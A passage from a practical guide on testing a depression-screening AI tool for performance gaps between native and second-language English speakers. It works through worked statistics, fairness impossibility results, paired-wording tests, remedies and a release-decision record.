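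This rule makes it harder for a developer to release a tool after a small study, whereas releasing the tool unless the data prove that the gap exceeds 10 points would make it easier. With 60 cases in group B, the observed gap would have to reach about 23 points before the whole interval was above 10. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows why ignoring the interval also fails. In one small group, the raw gap exceeded a fixed cutoff but the data could not confirm it, while in a large group, a gap under the cutoff was clearly real.

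### Choose which measure to equalize

The developer has chosen sensitivity, so it may not be able to promise equal predictive values as well. In the earlier example with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 49% of flags were correct at 10% prevalence and 68% at 20%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the equation behind this conflict. In the terms used here, it is:

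false alarm rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × sensitivity

The false alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. Suppose the developer wants 49% of flags to be correct in both groups and sensitivity to stay at 85%. In the group with 20% prevalence, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.25 × 1.06 × 0.85, or 22.5%, compared with 10% in the other group. Equal predictive values would therefore require more than twice as many false alarms per healthy person in the higher-prevalence group.

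Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The maker of COMPAS replied that its high-risk predictions were equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have met both standards.

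*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores and names medical testing among the fields it affects. The paper considers three requirements: the score is well calibrated in each group, people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. Even meeting them approximately requires one of those situations to be approximately true.

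Depression affects 10% of both groups in the example, so it is mathematically possible for the tool to have equal sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in both. These proofs therefore do not justify the differences in its performance between the groups.

### Test

| Result | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 | 600 | 4,600 |
| People with depression | 400 | 60 | 460 |
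| Correctly flagged | 340 | 42 | 382 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 85% (81% to 88%) | 70% (57% to 80%) | 83% (79% to 86%) |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Flags that are correct | 49% | 44% | 48% |
| Unflagged people who have depression | 1.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The pooled sensitivity of 83% would pass the 75% limit, but it hides the gap between the groups because group A supplies 87% of the cases. The difference in the last row is also easy to overlook. An unflagged person in group B is twice as likely to have depression as one in group A, but a developer could make the results sound nearly equal by advertising that 98% of unflagged people in group A and 96% in group B are free of depression.

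For the gap itself, the calculation is:

standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.062

95% interval = 15 ± (1.96 × 6.2) = about 3 to 27 points

The tool fails both limits. The lower end of group B's interval is 57%, below the 75% limit, and the gap could be as large as 27 points, above the 10-point limit. But the gap could also be as small as 3 points, so the study does not prove that it exceeds 10.

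Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B, so adding more native speakers would hardly reduce it. If the developer had split the same 4,600 interviews equally between the groups, it would have expected 230 cases in each, and the interval for a 15-point gap would have run from about 7 to 23 points.

The sensitivity intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which is more reliable in small groups than the simple formula used for the gap. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) simulated a different subgroup measure and found that simple 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% in groups of 200.

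Whether a gap counts as significant also depends on the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests each group against all other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. In the example, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is significant if the developer makes 8 comparisons, which lowers the level to 0.006, but not if it makes 20, which lowers it to 0.0025. A developer could therefore hide a real gap by testing many groups it doesn't expect to differ. Naming first language as the main comparison in advance prevents this.

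### Compare scores at equal severity

To check whether a difference in severity explains the gap, the developer can look for differential item functioning, where groups score differently at the same severity.

Depression questionnaires can have this problem too. Gonzalez and Pelham (2021) use the example of the CES-D, an older questionnaire that asks about crying. If Latino adults report crying more often than equally depressed people from other groups, more of them will reach the cutoff, including some with milder depression than people who fall below it. The question may also help identify real cases, so deleting it is not always the best solution. *Exploring the Impact of Deleting (or Retaining) a Biased Item* provides software for comparing the questionnaire's accuracy with and without the question.

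The example tool has no separate questions for messages and notes, but the developer can treat each flag as an answer. *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2023) adapts the method to algorithms in this way. The developer chooses a characteristic that ought to affect the decision, here the severity of depression as judged in the interview, and compares people with similar severity.

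| Severity | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 156 of 200 (78%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 points |
| More severe | 184 of 200 (92%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12 points |

Half of the depressed people in each group have milder depression, so severity does not explain the gap. The Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines the comparisons across severity levels, gives a value of 7.6, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. At equal severity, the odds of a flag are about 2.5 times as high in group A.

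The disadvantage could also vary with severity. Suk and Han call a difference uniform if the odds ratio between groups is the same at every level, and nonuniform if it changes. They test for this with a logistic regression:

log odds of a flag = a + b × severity + c × group + d × severity × group

The difference is uniform if only *c* differs from zero, and nonuniform if *d* does. For the example tool, the odds ratio is 2.4 at the milder level and 2.9 at the more severe one. With so few cases, these are close enough to treat the difference as uniform. A nonuniform difference might mean that the tool missed only mild depression in group B, which would be less dangerous.

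The comparison depends on an accurate measure of severity. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) explains that testers often match people on their total score for the same test, which is partly circular. The interview avoids that problem because it is separate from the tool. But if interviewers underestimate severity in group B, the comparison will match its members with people in group A who are less ill.

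The result also does not identify the cause. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) lists differential item functioning among the methods that can detect and describe a disparity but cannot explain it. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, lists several of the causes already described and adds that a model may weight the same features differently for different groups.

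### Change only the wording

To find out whether wording contributes, the developer can run the tool on pairs of texts that give the same clinical content in different words. There are several ways to make a pair.

- People who learned English as adults rewrite messages in their own words, or speakers of a dialect do so. This is the most realistic method, but they may change the meaning, so clinicians should check each pair without seeing the scores.
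- The developer adds one fact. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to a case description, such as a statement that the patient requires an interpreter, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs alone. This is quick and precise, but it tests the reaction to a label, not to how people write.
- Translators produce the same text in two languages. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses English and Chinese pairs to compare ratings of depression severity. The example tool would need this test before reading Spanish.

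Many such tests have lacked a control, so what looks like gender bias may be the model's response to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an older language model, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

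Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. With paraphrases as the control, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. This weakens the case that changes in gender or style affect models more than ordinary rewording does. The result is still not reassuring, because a model that changes its advice after a harmless paraphrase is unreliable for everyone. The method can still detect real bias, and it found a clear gender effect when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

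The developer should therefore make three versions of each message: the original, the rewritten one, and, as a control, a plain paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. If the test adds a phrase instead of rewriting the message, the control should add an irrelevant sentence. The developer should compare scores as well as flags, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 may reveal a pattern even if the message is still flagged.

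Suppose the developer tests 400 messages from depressed patients. Rewriting them in second-language English changes the flag for 48 (12%), and a plain paraphrase changes it for 20 (5%). More importantly, the second-language rewriting removes 40 flags and adds 8, while the paraphrase removes 10 and adds 10. The tool is evidently less likely to recognize depression in second-language English. The test doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap comes from wording, because the tool normally scores all of a patient's text together.

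### Decide what to do about the gap

| Remedy | Likely effect on the example tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data from group B and retrain | Could improve detection itself | Takes time, and may fail if the text carries little evidence of depression |
| Recalibrate the score | Makes a score of 0.3 mean the same in both groups | Does not improve the tool's ability to tell who is depressed |
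| Use a lower threshold for group B | Finds more cases at once | More false alarms and a legal risk |
| Narrow the intended use to native speakers | Stops clinics from relying on the tool where it is weak | Group B gets no benefit, and clinics may not know who belongs to it |
| Warn users in the labeling | Tells nurses not to trust a missing flag | Works only if they read it and have another way to screen |

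Specificity is 90% in both groups, so the tool finds a smaller share of cases in group B at the same rate of false alarms. The underlying problem is therefore that the tool separates depressed people from others less well in group B, rather than the choice of threshold, and only a better model or better input can fix that.

If the developer recalibrates everyone's scores with the same correction and keeps their order, it can get the same flags by moving the threshold. Recalibrating each group separately and then using one threshold in effect gives each group its own threshold, and carries the same legal risk as setting separate thresholds directly.

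Suppose that lowering the threshold raises sensitivity from 85% to 93% in group A and from 70% to 85% in group B, but reduces specificity from 90% to 80%.

| Change | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for group B only | 9 | 54 | None |
| Lower it for everyone | 41 | 414 | 8 points |

Lowering the threshold for group B alone would produce 6 false alarms per extra case found, instead of 10. But the clinic would be using a patient's first language to decide who gets a flag, which could lead to a complaint of national-origin discrimination. A threshold based on race or ethnicity would be even riskier. The 2026 change to the Title VI rules does not reduce these risks, because the law still forbids deliberate differences in treatment.

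A clinic could reply that it is correcting a measurement error, and that the law already requires it to account for language by providing interpreters. That defense seems reasonable for language but weaker for race. There is no public enforcement case about such a tool, so nobody can be sure how regulators would respond, and a developer should get legal advice before shipping separate thresholds. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids the problem but produces 360 more false alarms in group A.

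A warning works best alongside another way to find the cases the tool misses. If the clinic gave the PHQ-9 to every unflagged adult, and the questionnaire found 85% of the remaining cases in both groups, the clinic would find about 98% of all cases in group A and 96% in group B, narrowing the gap to about 2 points. These figures assume that the questionnaire works equally well in both groups and does not miss the same people as the tool. This approach could also be a problem for the company, because a clinic that gives everyone a questionnaire may not need the tool.

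In this example, the company should not release this version. The tool failed the company's own limits, and clinics can use a questionnaire in the meantime, so a delay would do patients little harm. The paired test result is a reason to collect more second-language English before retraining. After retraining, the company needs new test patients, including at least 196 with depression in each group, and preferably 323 in group B in case sensitivity is still near 70%. If the tool were already on sale, the company would need to warn clinics now, and could release the retrained version without a new FDA submission only if an authorized change control plan covered it.

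### Document the result

A one-page record like the one below lets a reviewer, a hospital committee or the next engineer see what the company planned, found and decided. Statuses are as of early December 2026.

| Line | Entry | Expectation it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, unchanged during testing | FDA's draft on AI devices (recommended, not final) |
| Intended use | Flags untreated adults in primary care who write in English, for follow-up by a nurse | The same draft, and FDA's decision-support guidance (final, not binding) |
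| Groups | First language, from participants' own answers; race, sex, age, dialect and literacy reported separately | STANDING Together (voluntary) |
| Reference standard | Semistructured interview in the patient's preferred language, with flags hidden | FDA's draft; TRIPOD+AI (voluntary unless a journal requires it) |
| Limits, dated before testing | At least 75% sensitivity in each group and a gap of no more than 10 points, judged by 95% intervals | FDA's draft; ISO 14971, the risk-management standard |
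| Cases | 400 in group A and 60 in group B; the plan called for 196 in each | FDA's draft; TRIPOD+AI |
| Overall sensitivity | 83% (79% to 86%) | FDA's draft |
| Sensitivity by group | A: 85% (81% to 88%). B: 70% (57% to 80%) | FDA's draft; source attributes (binding on certified record vendors until December 28, 2026) |
| Gap | 15 points (3 to 27). Fails | STANDING Together; helps clinics meet 45 CFR 92.210 (binding on them) |
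| Equal severity | Odds of a flag 2.5 times as high in group A | Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing (professional standard) |
| Paired wording | Second-language rewriting changed 12% of flags, mostly by removing them; paraphrasing changed 5% | FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which mentions dialect and literacy (sets no expectations) |
| Decision | Not released. Collect more group B text, retrain and test on new patients | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) |
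| Responsible person | Name, date and signature of the person who made the decision | ISO 14971; NIST's framework |
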